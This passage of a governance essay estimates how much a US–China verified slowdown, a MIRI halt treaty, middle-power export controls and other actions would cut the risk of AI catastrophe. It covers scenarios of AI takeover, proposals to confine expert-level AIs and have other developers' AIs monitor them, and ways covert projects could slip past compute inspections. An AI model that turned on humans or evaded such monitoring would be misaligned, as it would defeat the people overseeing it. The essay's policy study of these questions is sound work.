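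Disclosure could even increase the danger, because in the race model, teams that know one another's capabilities usually take more risks than teams that know nothing. The model doesn't cover disclosing precautions, which might reassure rivals instead. A law therefore has a better chance of slowing a race if it makes companies reveal how careful they are without revealing how far ahead they are.

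## A US–China agreement: the largest estimated effect

No American law can bind a developer in China, so a pause by the United States alone gains little more time than the country's lead over China. An agreement between the two countries would remove that limit. People who have estimated the effect of such an agreement think it would lower the probability of catastrophe by tens of percentage points, far more than anyone has estimated for a donor, a researcher or a company.

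The most detailed proposal is Plan A, a scenario published in July 2026 by six authors, including Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, who led the work. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, companies would build superintelligence in 2030 if governments did nothing, but a US–China deal delays it until 2040.

A US president proposes the deal in 2029. China accepts, partly because it is losing the race and would gain from an enforced tie. Both countries pause all new training while they set up inspections, but they keep running existing models. Research resumes in 2030. By 2035 AI matches the best human experts in every field, and the two countries hold it at that level for about five years. They confine these systems to guarded data centers, have AIs from other developers monitor them, and use them to work on making a superintelligence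 safe.

Kokotajlo describes the principles of the deal in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Governments ban the sudden acceleration that would follow if AI systems took over AI research. Companies publish their research but keep customers' conversations private. They also keep the finished model weights private, according to Axios' *First look*. Companies in many countries can then reach a similar level, so nobody gets an overwhelming lead.

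The deal also has to be reversible, because companies keep adding chips during the slowdown. In an interview summarized by Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo says that if the deal broke down after some years, a new race could have 10 to 100 times as much computing power as the old one and would run correspondingly faster. The authors therefore want the two countries to be able to destroy any data center built after the deal. Each country could hold a switch that disables the other's machines, or each could build its data centers where the other can reach them without starting a world war, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. The authors call this "mutually assured compute destruction".

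### How each country would check the other

Governments can hide a research idea far more easily than a large data center. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) recommends checking computing power for this reason. It adds that the computing power used in frontier training has doubled about every six months for a decade. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in.

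Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, describes the procedure in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new chips, which comes from a few factories. Most existing chips are in data centers too large to hide, and the countries trace the rest through the chipmakers' customer records. They then move nearly all existing chips into data centers that both can audit.

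According to Hamamoto's *What Is AI 2040?* (2026), a summary of the scenario and its supplements, companies first declare purchases of more than 10,000 "H100-equivalents", a unit based on a widely used Nvidia chip. Within a year, the count includes everyone who holds more than about 2,800, or 0.001% of the world total. By then, each country is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of AI computing power. Alexander puts the figure at 1.5%.

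Inspectors must also find out what the chips are doing. The plan relies on devices that can detect whether a data center is training a new model or running an existing one, and Alexander expects these to take one or two years to develop. According to an estimate reported by 80,000 Hours, the first set would cost less than $10 billion, and verification would add 0.1–1% to the price of each new data center, or $10–100 million for a $10 billion data center.

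### The authors' probabilities

Kokotajlo believes that, under current conditions, AIs would more likely than not turn on humans. He puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% if Plan A goes ahead, and compares this to playing Russian roulette with everyone. The authors give a 5–20% chance that something like Plan A happens.

One of them, Eli Lifland, has also compared Plan A with the alternatives. His estimates assume that the United States attempts each plan from early 2029. Hamamoto reports Lifland's chances of avoiding an AI takeover, which the table converts into risks of a takeover. The fourth column gives the range of odds across five authors, and the last column is calculated from Lifland's risks.

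| Plan | Time from automated coding to AI that could take over | Risk of AI takeover | Odds that it happens | Basis points removed if one point of probability moves to Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown with China | about 6 years | 28% | 3–15% | – |
| B: sabotage China's projects and spend the lead on safety | 2–3 years | 50% | 8–15% | 22 |
| C+: slow down through domestic regulation | 1.5 years | 55% | 8–25% | 27 |
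| C: the leading company spends some of its lead on safety | 1.1 years | 60% | 10–20% | 32 |
| D: race at almost full speed | 1 year | 75% | 25–50% | 47 |

Lifland is "very much not confident" in the exact figures, though he is confident that Plan A is much better than plans B to D. The gap between A and D comes largely from his assumption that researchers would do a million researcher-years of safety work under Plan A and 200 in a race.

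His co-authors agree with him more about Plan A, the deal, than about Plan D, the race. They put the risk of takeover at 19–30% under Plan A, but under Plan D Kokotajlo puts it at 90% and Ryan Greenblatt at 45%. Moving one percentage point of probability from the race to the deal would therefore remove at least 60 basis points of risk by Kokotajlo's estimate of the race, and at most 26 by Greenblatt's. In an earlier version of these plans, Greenblatt's (2025) estimates ranged from 7% with strong international cooperation to 75% if developers made almost no effort.

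Kokotajlo's 15% doesn't fit well with these numbers. Catastrophe of any kind should be at least as likely as AI takeover, yet none of the authors puts takeover under Plan A below 19%. He may have had a better-run version of the deal in mind, or his answer may vary from day to day. Either way, the estimate is uncertain by at least several percentage points.

### What a one-point better chance of a deal is worth

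"More likely than not" means more than 50%, so 50% is a cautious figure for Kokotajlo's risk without a deal. The calculation is then short:

*effect of a deal = 15% − 50% = −35 percentage points*

*effect of making the deal one point more likely = 1% × −35 points = −0.35 points, or 35 basis points removed*

That is 3,500 microdooms, about 700 times what the logarithmic model gives for adding one safety researcher to a field of 3,500. At Zhang's comfortable bar of $100 million per basis point, a funder could justify spending $3.5 billion to raise the chance of a deal from 10% to 11%. Lifland's table implies a similar number, since moving one percentage point of probability to Plan A removes about 37 basis points of risk if the other plans lose probability in proportion to the midpoints of the authors' odds.

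The agreement between the two results is weak evidence, since Kokotajlo and Lifland are colleagues. Kokotajlo's two probabilities are also one person's estimates, and they describe different events. AIs could turn on people without destroying them, and a total catastrophe could result from a war or an engineered pandemic that no AI chose to start. The difference between the two probabilities is therefore only a rough guide to what he thinks the deal would achieve.

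His 15% estimate of the probability of catastrophe is also conditional on a deal existing. Governments that sign such a deal are probably more worried and more competent than average, and might have acted even without it. If the risk in those worlds would have been 40% without a deal, the deal itself lowers it by 25 percentage points, not 35, and making the deal one percentage point more likely lowers the risk by 25 basis points.

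Making a deal certain would lower the risk by less than the full 35 points, because the baseline already includes some chance of a deal. If that chance is 10%, the overall risk is 46.5%, and a guaranteed deal would lower it by 31.5 points.

No one seems to have published an estimate of how much any campaign, research program or round of talks would raise the probability of an agreement. Even a project that raised it by a thousandth of a percentage point would avert 3.5 microdooms. But projects can backfire. The authors worry, for instance, that politicians could turn Plan B into sabotage without a slowdown, and an advocate who makes Americans more afraid of Chinese AI may make such sabotage more likely, rather than a deal.

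### A halt instead of a slowdown

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's governance team, proposes a halt in progress toward superintelligence that could last for decades. The United States and China would govern the halt through an executive council and bring in as many other countries as possible.

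The treaty would ban any training run above 10²⁴ computing operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the ban would have covered it. California's safety law, by comparison, starts to apply at 10²⁶ operations.

Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. An H100 performs very roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training might use half of that. At that rate, 16 of them would reach the lower threshold in about two weeks and the upper one in four years.

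The treaty would also ban research that makes general AI more capable. Scher and colleagues regret this but consider it necessary, because better methods have cut the computing needed for a given capability by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a training run of 10²² operations would achieve what takes 10²⁴ now. To enforce the ban, governments would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. This may be feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Inspectors would also check permitted training runs for unfamiliar methods, which would suggest forbidden research.

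Countries that refused to join would face export controls on chips and then sanctions. If one of them still worked toward superintelligence, members could disrupt its projects. Scher and colleagues think a deal between the United States and China with no enforcement elsewhere would gain only a couple of years before the next developer caught up.

They give no probability that the treaty would prevent a catastrophe. They think the treaty would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it today, but they admit that the political will to do so does not exist. They would start with transparency measures and build up to the full treaty in stages.

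Plan A expresses some sympathy for a halt and says it might even be better than its own proposal. It decides against a halt because it expects one to collapse within a decade or so, with less safety research done by then. Nate Soares, also of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, by contrast expects people who work on alignment with the help of AIs to settle on wrong answers, according to thezvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. But he thinks an attempt at Plan A might produce enough evidence of danger to persuade leaders to stop. So someone who prefers a halt could still value a higher chance of Plan A, though for a different reason and probably at fewer than 35 basis points per percentage point.

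### Hidden chips and cheaper algorithms

Scher and colleagues argue that the danger from hidden chips depends on their absolute number and not only on their share of the world's stock. If 2,800 H100-equivalents are 0.001% of that stock, the whole stock is about 280 million. Losing track of 1% would then mean losing track of 2.8 million, which is 175,000 times what they would let anyone keep unmonitored.

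Under Plan A the hidden share of chips shrinks because the monitored projects keep growing. In the scenario, the world has 60 billion H100-equivalents by 2034, of which 2.8 million would be about 0.005%. Alexander reports the team's calculation that a country secretly using 1.5% of today's chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. This is a reply to the fear that a cheat would come to dominate everyone else, but it is less convincing for accidents, since a covert project could lose control of its AI while still far behind. Stronger and better-guarded AIs elsewhere might then contain the damage. Under a halt, legal projects stop advancing, so a cheat has less to overtake and the limit on unmonitored chips has to be much stricter.

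A more basic objection is that researchers may discover a way to build superintelligence on modest hardware. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement thinks that they probably will and that inspecting data centers would not stop them. He would restrict the spread of new methods, as the United States has done with military radar, whereas Plan A requires companies to publish their research.

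One author replied that such restrictions would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI is safe, but that he would consider them if they had enough support. The plan does slow the search for better algorithms and relies more on adding chips, which governments can switch off. Another commenter pointed out that if Washington and Beijing kept a very efficient method secret from everyone else, either could run it without the other noticing.

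Supporters also think such a discovery is unlikely. In the discussion of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, one reply is that sudden breakthroughs that need little computing power have been rare. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* adds that the largest successful training run on geographically scattered chips reached about 0.1% of frontier scale. Ordinary devices would be even less effective, and training a single frontier model on them would take 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world.

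These replies hold for a few years. If the computing needed to reach a given capability keeps falling to a third each year, then in a little over six years a training run with 0.1% of the computing used for today's frontier models could match them. Inspections could then miss a dangerous project, unless the effort to slow algorithmic progress had worked. Alexander accepts that the deal has to achieve its purpose within a decade or two.

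### Whether the deal would last

Arms control has a mixed record. Treaties limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons held for decades before the last one expired in 2026, while the nuclear agreement with Iran lasted only about two years. An AI agreement would have to last at least ten years, and both countries would be tempted to leave as AI became more valuable.

Kokotajlo's 15% estimate implies that the deal would probably last. If a lasting deal removed all the risk and a collapse returned it to 50%, the chance of collapse could be at most 30%. If a lasting deal still left a 5% risk, the limit would be 22%. The risk after a collapse may be lower than 50%, because a deal that failed after six years would still have allowed six years of safety research. It may also be higher, because the new race would have far more chips.

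The threat to destroy new data centers is meant to prevent that faster race, and it depends on other countries agreeing to host them. One critic quoted by thezvi can't imagine Canadian voters letting China build thousands of data centers, especially if the reason is that Canada is a soft target. thezvi thinks the economic benefits might persuade them. A government that breaks the deal would also have a strong reason to disable its rival's switches first, so the means of carrying out the threat need as much inspection as the chips.

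### Power after a deal

An agreement that lets two governments track nearly every AI chip gives them a great deal of power. Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse the monitoring, but argue that without a treaty, perhaps one to ten people at a private company could control a superintelligence, with hardly anyone able to stop them.

Plan A would have dozens of companies at a similar level and make their training methods public, so that nobody can secretly build an AI loyal to one leader. The review *Plan A by AI 2040* finds this plausible and gives about a 70% chance that the plan would lead to many AIs of roughly equal strength.

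Lifland's estimates suggest that avoiding a takeover doesn't guarantee a great future. He gives Plan A a 72% chance of avoiding a takeover but only a 42% chance of a great future. The other 30% covers futures in which people keep control but things go badly or only fairly well. A permanent dictatorship would fall in this group and wouldn't count as an AI catastrophe, so the 35 points exclude the deal's effect on the chance of one.

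### If the risk is much lower

The journalist Timothy B. Lee finds the scenario implausible because he doesn't believe that superintelligence would be close to all-powerful. According to Hamamoto, James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute doubts its economics, particularly the projection of 50% growth in a single year even during the slowdown. thezvi, who takes the danger seriously, says that people who think superintelligence is far off should oppose Plan A.

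The value of a deal is proportional to the baseline risk. Cutting the risk from 50% to 15% removes 70% of it. The same proportional cut to the median AI researcher's estimate of 10% would remove seven percentage points, so each extra percentage point of probability that a deal happens would reduce the risk by 7 basis points. With the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%, a deal would remove 0.27 percentage points, and each extra point of probability would reduce the risk by about 0.27 basis points, or 27 microdooms. At Zhang's bar, a donor could still justify paying about $27 million for one extra point. It is far less clear that governments should accept ten years of restrictions for a deal that removes 0.27 percentage points of risk, especially since slower AI could also delay cures for diseases or defenses against pandemics.

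### The official talks

The two governments are discussing AI, but their talks cover much less than such an agreement would. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported. China calls the latter the China–U.S. AI Dialogue. The next exchange was due by November, and as of December neither side appears to have announced inspections or limits on training as a result.

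IFP recommends that the United States use the dialogue to draft joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways to verify compliance. The monitoring devices would take a year or two to develop, and a government that wanted a deal in a crisis might not have that long.

Inspections will probably be the hardest issue to agree on. In the scenario's versions of plans B, C and D, the two countries negotiate, but the talks fail because the United States won't let China check American data centers. If each country agreed to let the other inspect even one of its data centers, that would be a better sign of a coming deal than several more rounds of talks.

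## Middle powers and the chip supply chain

The United States and China both depend on other countries for the equipment behind their AI systems. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea have no company among the leading AI developers, but they make machines and parts that frontier data centers cannot currently do without. Diplomats call such countries middle powers, a loose term for states that rank below the two superpowers but still have some influence. Apart from the European Union's power to restrict models on its own market, these exports are the main way such countries could change the probability of catastrophe.

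### From lithography to data centers

A lithography machine uses light to print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of EUV machines, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). Foundries, factories that make chips to other companies' designs, use these machines to produce processors for Nvidia and its competitors. Most AI processors also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips placed close to the processor. The finished hardware goes into data centers.

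The table gives the latest shares. The foundry figures come from the research firm TrendForce, as reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) and The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). The memory figures come from EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix's HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026) and add up to 101% because of rounding. The estimate for data centers comes from *Capability club*, by the European think tank ECFR.

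| Step | Who dominates it | Share | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | ASML, Netherlands | 100% | none |
| Fabrication | TSMC, Taiwan | 72.5% of foundry revenue, second quarter of 2026 | Samsung, South Korea, 5.9%; SMIC, China, 5.4% |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK hynix, South Korea | 50% of revenue, second quarter of 2026 | Samsung, South Korea, 33%; Micron, United States, 18% |
| Data centers | United States and China | about 90% of supercomputing capacity | all other countries, about 10% |

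TSMC's share covers all contract-made chips. Its most advanced production lines are full, largely with orders for AI servers, so its share of AI processors is probably higher. Shares of the memory market change quickly. SK hynix had 58% one quarter earlier, and in January Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix has won two-thirds of Nvidia's next-gen high-bandwidth memory orders* (2026) reported that SK hynix had won about two-thirds of Nvidia's orders for the newest generation.

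### Why a small supplier can matter

If a product needs several inputs in fixed proportions, the scarcest one limits how much anyone can make:

*new AI processors = the smallest number that lithography, fabrication or memory allows*

If SK hynix and Samsung both stopped deliveries, only Micron's 18% of the supply would be left. Production of processors that need this memory would fall by about four-fifths until other suppliers expanded, even though South Korea trains none of the leading models. A supplier's leverage also depends little on the price of what it sells. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency preserving choice between the United States and China* reports that five American technology companies expect to invest more than $700 billion in 2026. ASML's entire revenue in 2025 was €32.7 billion, roughly a twentieth of that amount.

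*How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026) finds such chokepoints valuable in almost every future it considers, and most valuable if AI advances quickly and the best models are far ahead of the cheap ones. The paper is mainly concerned with access to frontier AI, though. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign users of its Mythos and Fable models, less than two weeks after the company had extended Mythos access to fifteen partner countries. Washington later lifted the ban, but a country with a chokepoint could threaten to retaliate against another one. A government that trades its leverage for access to frontier AI can't also use that leverage to slow its development.

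Stocks and substitutes limit how long a cut-off has any effect:

*length of the shortage = (time the input is withheld or time needed to replace it, whichever is shorter) − time that stocks last*

IO+ reports that the Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough older lithography machines for three years of expansion. A ban on new sales would leave the two companies short for two years if China needed five years to replace those machines, but would achieve nothing if it needed only three. Even in a shortage, existing factories would keep making chips and data centers would keep training models, so computing power would grow more slowly but not shrink. A ban on lithography machines mainly affects factories that open later, whereas a ban on memory would affect processors due for delivery this year.

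Substitutes are also appearing in memory. CXMT earned 7% of revenue from DRAM, the class of memory chips that includes high-bandwidth memory, in the second quarter of 2026, nearly double its share a year before. Herald Business's *Micron closes in on SK hynix in DRAM market share* quotes an analyst who wonders how much of CXMT's new capital will go into high-bandwidth memory.

The risk of American retaliation also limits what middle powers can do. After tariff talks with Canada collapsed in August, Washington put a 50% tariff on at least $20 billion of Canadian goods, according to GZERO Media's *Stuck in the middle?*. Canada, which had no hostile army on its border, matched the tariffs. Taiwan and South Korea rely on American military support against their neighbors, and the Netherlands belongs to NATO. All three can restrict China's supplies with Washington's approval. To slow frontier AI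 development, they would have to restrict American companies, and they could lose their main ally by doing so.

### The Dutch restrictions on lithography machines

The Dutch government has used its chokepoint, though mostly at American insistence. In 2019, under heavy pressure from Washington, it blocked ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to China at the last minute, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). Chinese chipmakers turned to deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, an older type they could still buy. In 2023 the Dutch restricted some of those too. In January 2024 ASML told investors that it expected no licenses that year to sell China its most advanced immersion DUV models, the NXT:2000 and later. Mint's *US-China tech war* reports that the company thought this would cost it 10–15% of its equipment sales there.

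These rules still allowed China to buy many DUV machines. Its chipmakers spent more than $13 billion on them between 2024 and early 2026, and more than 300 are now thought to be running in Chinese factories. Engineers can use these machines to make advanced chips, including Huawei's Ascend AI processors, by exposing each wafer several times, but this costs more and produces more defective chips.

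The evidence on how much this has reduced China's AI capacity is indirect. UDN's *陸三大晶圓代工廠第2季合計市占率8.5% 低於去年水準* reports that the three main Chinese foundries had 8.5% of the world market in the second quarter of 2026, down from about 9.7% in 2022. We would expect such a fall if the controls kept China out of the most advanced production. But the figure covers all contract-made chips, and a company's share can fall while its output rises, particularly when an AI boom sends most new orders to TSMC. Neither this figure nor the gap between American and Chinese models can separate the effect of the Dutch restrictions from that of the American ones, and the gap depends on research and copying as well as on chips. Washington has also offset some of the effect by letting Nvidia sell advanced chips to China in return for a quarter of the proceeds.

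China is also trying to build its own EUV machines. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a Chinese team led by former ASML engineers had built a prototype, according to Verdict's *ASML asserts compliance with China export controls on EUV machines*. A working prototype can still be years away from a machine that a factory can run every day. The restrictions have probably made the project more urgent, so their effect may shrink over time.

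It is unclear how much of the effect was due to the Dutch government. If it had refused in 2019, the United States might have claimed jurisdiction over machines containing American technology. The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in Congress in April 2026, would claim that jurisdiction if allies did not adopt American rules within 150 days. It would also end the servicing of machines already in China. Without ASML's maintenance, the share of usable chips would start to fall within 12 to 18 months. Because China has stockpiled machines, restricting servicing would now have more effect than restricting new sales. Critics reply that Chinese firms could take the machines apart and copy them.

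The Dutch government formally rejected the bill in November. China provided a third of ASML's revenue in 2025, and the company's finance chief warned that a full servicing ban could cut operating income by 16–17%. Beijing might also limit exports of raw materials, and it has threatened heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to comply with other countries' sanctions. In The Straits Times' *Netherlands lobbies US to drop chip curbs targeting ASML sales*, the Dutch trade minister accepts that sensitive technology can harm security but insists that any restrictions must be voluntary.

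Effective restrictions on China would lengthen the American lead, and so the time that the United States could gain by pausing alone. They would not postpone the first dangerous AI system if an American company is going to build it. Suppose the Dutch rules account for three months of the American lead. If twelve well-used months remove 200 basis points of risk, as in the earlier coalition example, those three months could remove 50, but only if American developers paused.

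The race model of Armstrong and colleagues gives another reason for caution about export restrictions, which could increase enmity as well as the American lead. In the earlier example, with an American lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the probability of disaster was 40%. If export restrictions increase the lead to 0.4, the probability falls to 20%. If they also raise enmity to 0.7, the probability is 43%, slightly higher than without the restrictions.

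### Proposals for a coalition

Several middle powers acting together would have more leverage than one, and could share the harm from any retaliation. The most ambitious plan is in *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, which builds on an earlier paper by the same group, *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*. The earlier paper predicts that an unrestrained race will end in dominance by one superpower, loss of control over AI or a major war. A middle power could ally itself with one superpower, a strategy the paper calls the "Vassal's Wager", but this would depend on that superpower winning the race, keeping control of its AI and avoiding a major war. Even then, the middle power would have no protection against its ally.

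The plan's alternative is a treaty that any country can join. It takes effect once its members represent at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population. The European Union and India would together just meet both conditions. Until then, signatories can show that they are willing without giving anything up or provoking a superpower. Members would accept inspections like those Scher and colleagues propose for a US–China treaty, and would press all other countries to accept them too.

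Treaty members first put pressure on non-members by controlling exports of AI hardware and software and limiting imports of their AI services. If a country outside the treaty crosses agreed limits on dangerous research, all members respond together, first with tighter controls, then with targeted sanctions and embargoes, and finally with complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, members could treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defense. As more countries join, the remaining countries lose more by staying out. Eventually one superpower might join to weaken the other, which would then be almost alone outside the treaty.

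The paper says its plan depends critically on timing. Trade pressure may be enough if countries act early. But once a superpower believes superintelligence is within reach, it may accept enormous temporary losses for a chance of total victory, and even complete isolation might not stop it. Anthropic's November filing on AI-driven acceleration suggests there may not be much time left. The more extreme measures the plan keeps in reserve could also start the war it is meant to prevent.

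The membership rule also has a weakness, because it is based on people and money instead of control over chokepoints. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea together have only about 1% of the world's population, so they could not bring the treaty into force alone. A coalition without Taiwan and South Korea could bring it into force but would have little control over fabrication and memory. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, to which Scher and colleagues belong, argues that a halt doesn't need every country if the participating countries control advanced chips, factories and cloud access. Middle powers could supply most of the factories but not the cloud access, since most data centers are in the United States and China.

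Superpowers can also get members to abandon a coalition one at a time. Carnegie Endowment's *The Middle Power Moment* (2026) predicts that both superpowers will try to thwart such coalitions, whose members already have different interests and values. Emma Ashford of the Stimson Center, quoted by GZERO Media, thinks middle powers achieve most when they pick narrow issues and avoid confronting the great powers directly. The proposed treaty is broad and confronts them directly.

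Governments have so far endorsed much milder measures. On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The EU and 20 countries, including Australia, Canada, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, support it, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026). The leaders want companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators access, and they want governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore an institution that could set standards and help verify that they are met. Norway's prime minister compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

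The call is not binding and carries no penalties. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* adds that the text does not expressly ask for a slowdown, and describes Singapore as the only Asian signatory. The Emirates and Kazakhstan also signed, but the description suggests that South Korea and Japan had not. Taiwan is not a UN member, so an institution run by UN members would leave out the country that makes most of the chips.

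Other writers would use middle powers' leverage for different ends. Forethought's *How can the middle powers avoid getting…* advises them to secure access to American frontier models rather than build their own, and later to make sure that any superintelligence would refuse to crush them. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment argues in *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* that they should instead pool their resources and build frontier models together. This might protect their independence, but it would add another competitor to the race.

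### Two missing estimates

None of these proposals includes an estimate of how likely it is to prevent a catastrophe. Calculating a coalition's effect would require estimating the probability of catastrophe if the coalition forms and enforces its rules, and the probability if the same countries form no coalition.

Kokotajlo roughly estimates the risk at 15% with a US–China deal and 50% without one. On those figures, a coalition that raised the chance of a deal from 10% to 15% would lower the overall risk by 175 basis points. But if its threats also led the superpowers to hurry or hide their work, and so raised the risk without a deal to 52%, the overall risk would fall by only 5 basis points, from 46.5% to 46.45%.

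A single country has a smaller effect than the coalition, because it can only make the coalition more likely to form or succeed. In the more favorable case, Dutch membership would reduce the risk by 17.5 basis points if it made the coalition ten percentage points more likely to form.

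## The estimates side by side, and why the shares do not add up

Three of the eight cases have no published estimate: Anthropic's restraint, the companies' pauses and joint promises of 2026, and a coalition of middle powers. The table puts figures for the other five on one scale. The figures for the researcher come from the career models in *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety*, and those for a US–China agreement come from members of the AI Futures Project.

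| Actor | Action | Risk removed, in basis points | Source and date | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donor | a $10 million grant | 0.0005 | Cotra, 2021 | bar |
| Donor | a $10 million grant | 0.1 | Zhang, 2021 | bar |
| Donor | a $10 million grant | 0.37 | Sempere, published 2026 | guessed average of past work |
| Researcher | one more career in a field of 350 | 0.1–0.49 | *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety*, 2023 | model |
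| Researcher | one more career in a field of 3,500 | 0.05 | the same model with a newer headcount | model |
| Anthropic | holding back alone | – | – | none |
| OpenAI and other companies | the pauses and the accord of 2026 | – | – | none |
| US government | $400 billion over ten years, mostly against pandemics | at least 10, preferred estimate 50 | Shulman and Thornley, for the decade from 2025 | judgment |
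| US government | one year's GDP spent on AI safety | 25 | Jones, 2025 | assumption in a model |
| United States alone | slowing down through domestic regulation instead of racing | 2,000 | Lifland, 2026 | judgment |
| United States and China | a verified slowdown | 3,500 | Kokotajlo, 2026 | judgment |
| United States and China | a verified slowdown instead of racing | 4,700 | Lifland, 2026 | judgment |
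| Middle powers | a coalition against superintelligence | – | – | none |

The outcomes differ from row to row, from existential risk of every kind in Zhang's figure to a takeover by AI in Lifland's.

By these figures, Kokotajlo's deal removes 7,000 to 70,000 times as much risk as one more career. This ratio hardly depends on how dangerous AI is. If the risk of extinction is 0.38%, as the superforecasters estimate, the deal would remove 27 basis points and one more career in a field of 3,500 would remove at most about 0.003 basis points, or 9,000 times less.

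But no single actor can choose to have a treaty the way a person can choose a career. A diplomat or campaigner who raised the probability of a deal by 1 in 70,000 would reduce the probability of catastrophe by 0.05 basis points, as much as one more safety researcher would. A treaty would also depend on work counted in other rows, such as research that a donor pays for and a government's decision to negotiate, so adding up the rows would count some of the same reduction more than once.

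### A ranking of institutions

In early 2022, the Effective Institutions Project's *A landscape analysis of institutional improvement* ranked governments, companies and other organizations by how much good a donor could do by improving their decisions. One of its two measures was the reduction in existential risk from all sources over the next 100 years.

The group began with a list of 1,207 institutions, the membership of 55 global commissions and a survey answered by 30 of 92 experts. From these, it selected 77 institutions and wrote profiles of 41. For each profiled institution, it imagined a budget of $100 million and a strategy tailored to it. The group then estimated the benefits using a model with more than 1,700 variables, allowing for how hard the institution is to influence and for improvements that would have happened anyway.

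The group put existential risk at about 8% and estimated that improving all 41 institutions could lower it by up to 1.2 percentage points. Ten of them accounted for more than 70% of that reduction: Alphabet, Amazon, DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, the European Union, the US Congress, the US National Security Council, the Executive Office of the US President and the Politburo of the Chinese Communist Party.

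The Executive Office, which includes the president's advisers and the budget office, also ranked in the top ten for improving lives over the next decade. One reader worked out its contribution from the group's spreadsheet. The investment would halve the existential risk connected with the office, but 40% of that improvement would have happened anyway. The rest would lower total existential risk by 13.5 basis points. These numbers imply that the model attributes about 0.45 of the 8 percentage points to the office:

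*0.45 points × 50% × 60% = 0.135 points, or 13.5 basis points.*

The reader assumed that the office would cost $10 billion over the century, or about $740 million per basis point. Ian David Moss, who directed the project, replied that the estimate was for a single commitment of $100 million, which works out to $7.4 million per basis point, less than a tenth of Zhang's comfortable bar. Moss added that the group had worked harder on the order of the ranking than on the absolute numbers. The reader still thought the corrected figure was quite optimistic.

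The Effective Institutions Project describes its figures as something like an upper bound, and they leave out any harm that a campaign to influence an institution might cause by accident. The whole analysis took 250 to 300 hours, and most of the 41 profiles relied on desk research by people with no special knowledge of the institution.

Readers also doubted that the opportunities are as concentrated as the result suggests. The group had mostly profiled institutions already famous for their power, so it was unlikely to find a small one that mattered more. One reader proposed testing this by adding a few obscure bodies, such as the unit that implements the Biological Weapons Convention. Moss said his own confidence in the finding was moderately low. The AI companies rank high because of a collection of risk estimates in which AI was far ahead of other dangers. If too many of those estimates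 came from pessimists about AI, the companies rank too high.

The list is also out of date. Anthropic, ASML and TSMC are not in the top ten. In 2022 Anthropic was a new company that some of OpenAI's safety researchers had left to start.

The 13.5 basis points measure a donor's influence on the Executive Office, which is their main limitation as an estimate of what one actor can do. A president who used the powers of the office to reach a deal with China could have a much larger effect. Kokotajlo estimates that such a deal would remove 35 percentage points of risk, compared with the 0.45 that the model attributes to the office. Part of the difference comes from his much higher baseline. But the group also had to divide responsibility among institutions that make decisions together, and it found no settled way to do this. If a result needs both Washington and Beijing, it is not obvious how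 much of it to attribute to each.

### Shares above and below 100%

Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% unless two developers both hold back, which lowers it to 5%. Once one has firmly agreed to hold back, the other's decision changes the risk by the full 15 percentage points. After both have held back, each can correctly say that the risk would be 15 points higher if it had not. The two effects add up to 30 points, twice the total reduction.

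Before either has decided, the effect depends on what the other is likely to do:

*effect of holding back = 15 points × probability that the other developer holds back*

A developer that holds back lowers the probability of catastrophe by 1.5 percentage points if its rival has a 10% chance of also holding back, and by 13.5 points if that chance is 90%. A developer can therefore make its rival's restraint more valuable by promising to hold back if the rival does.

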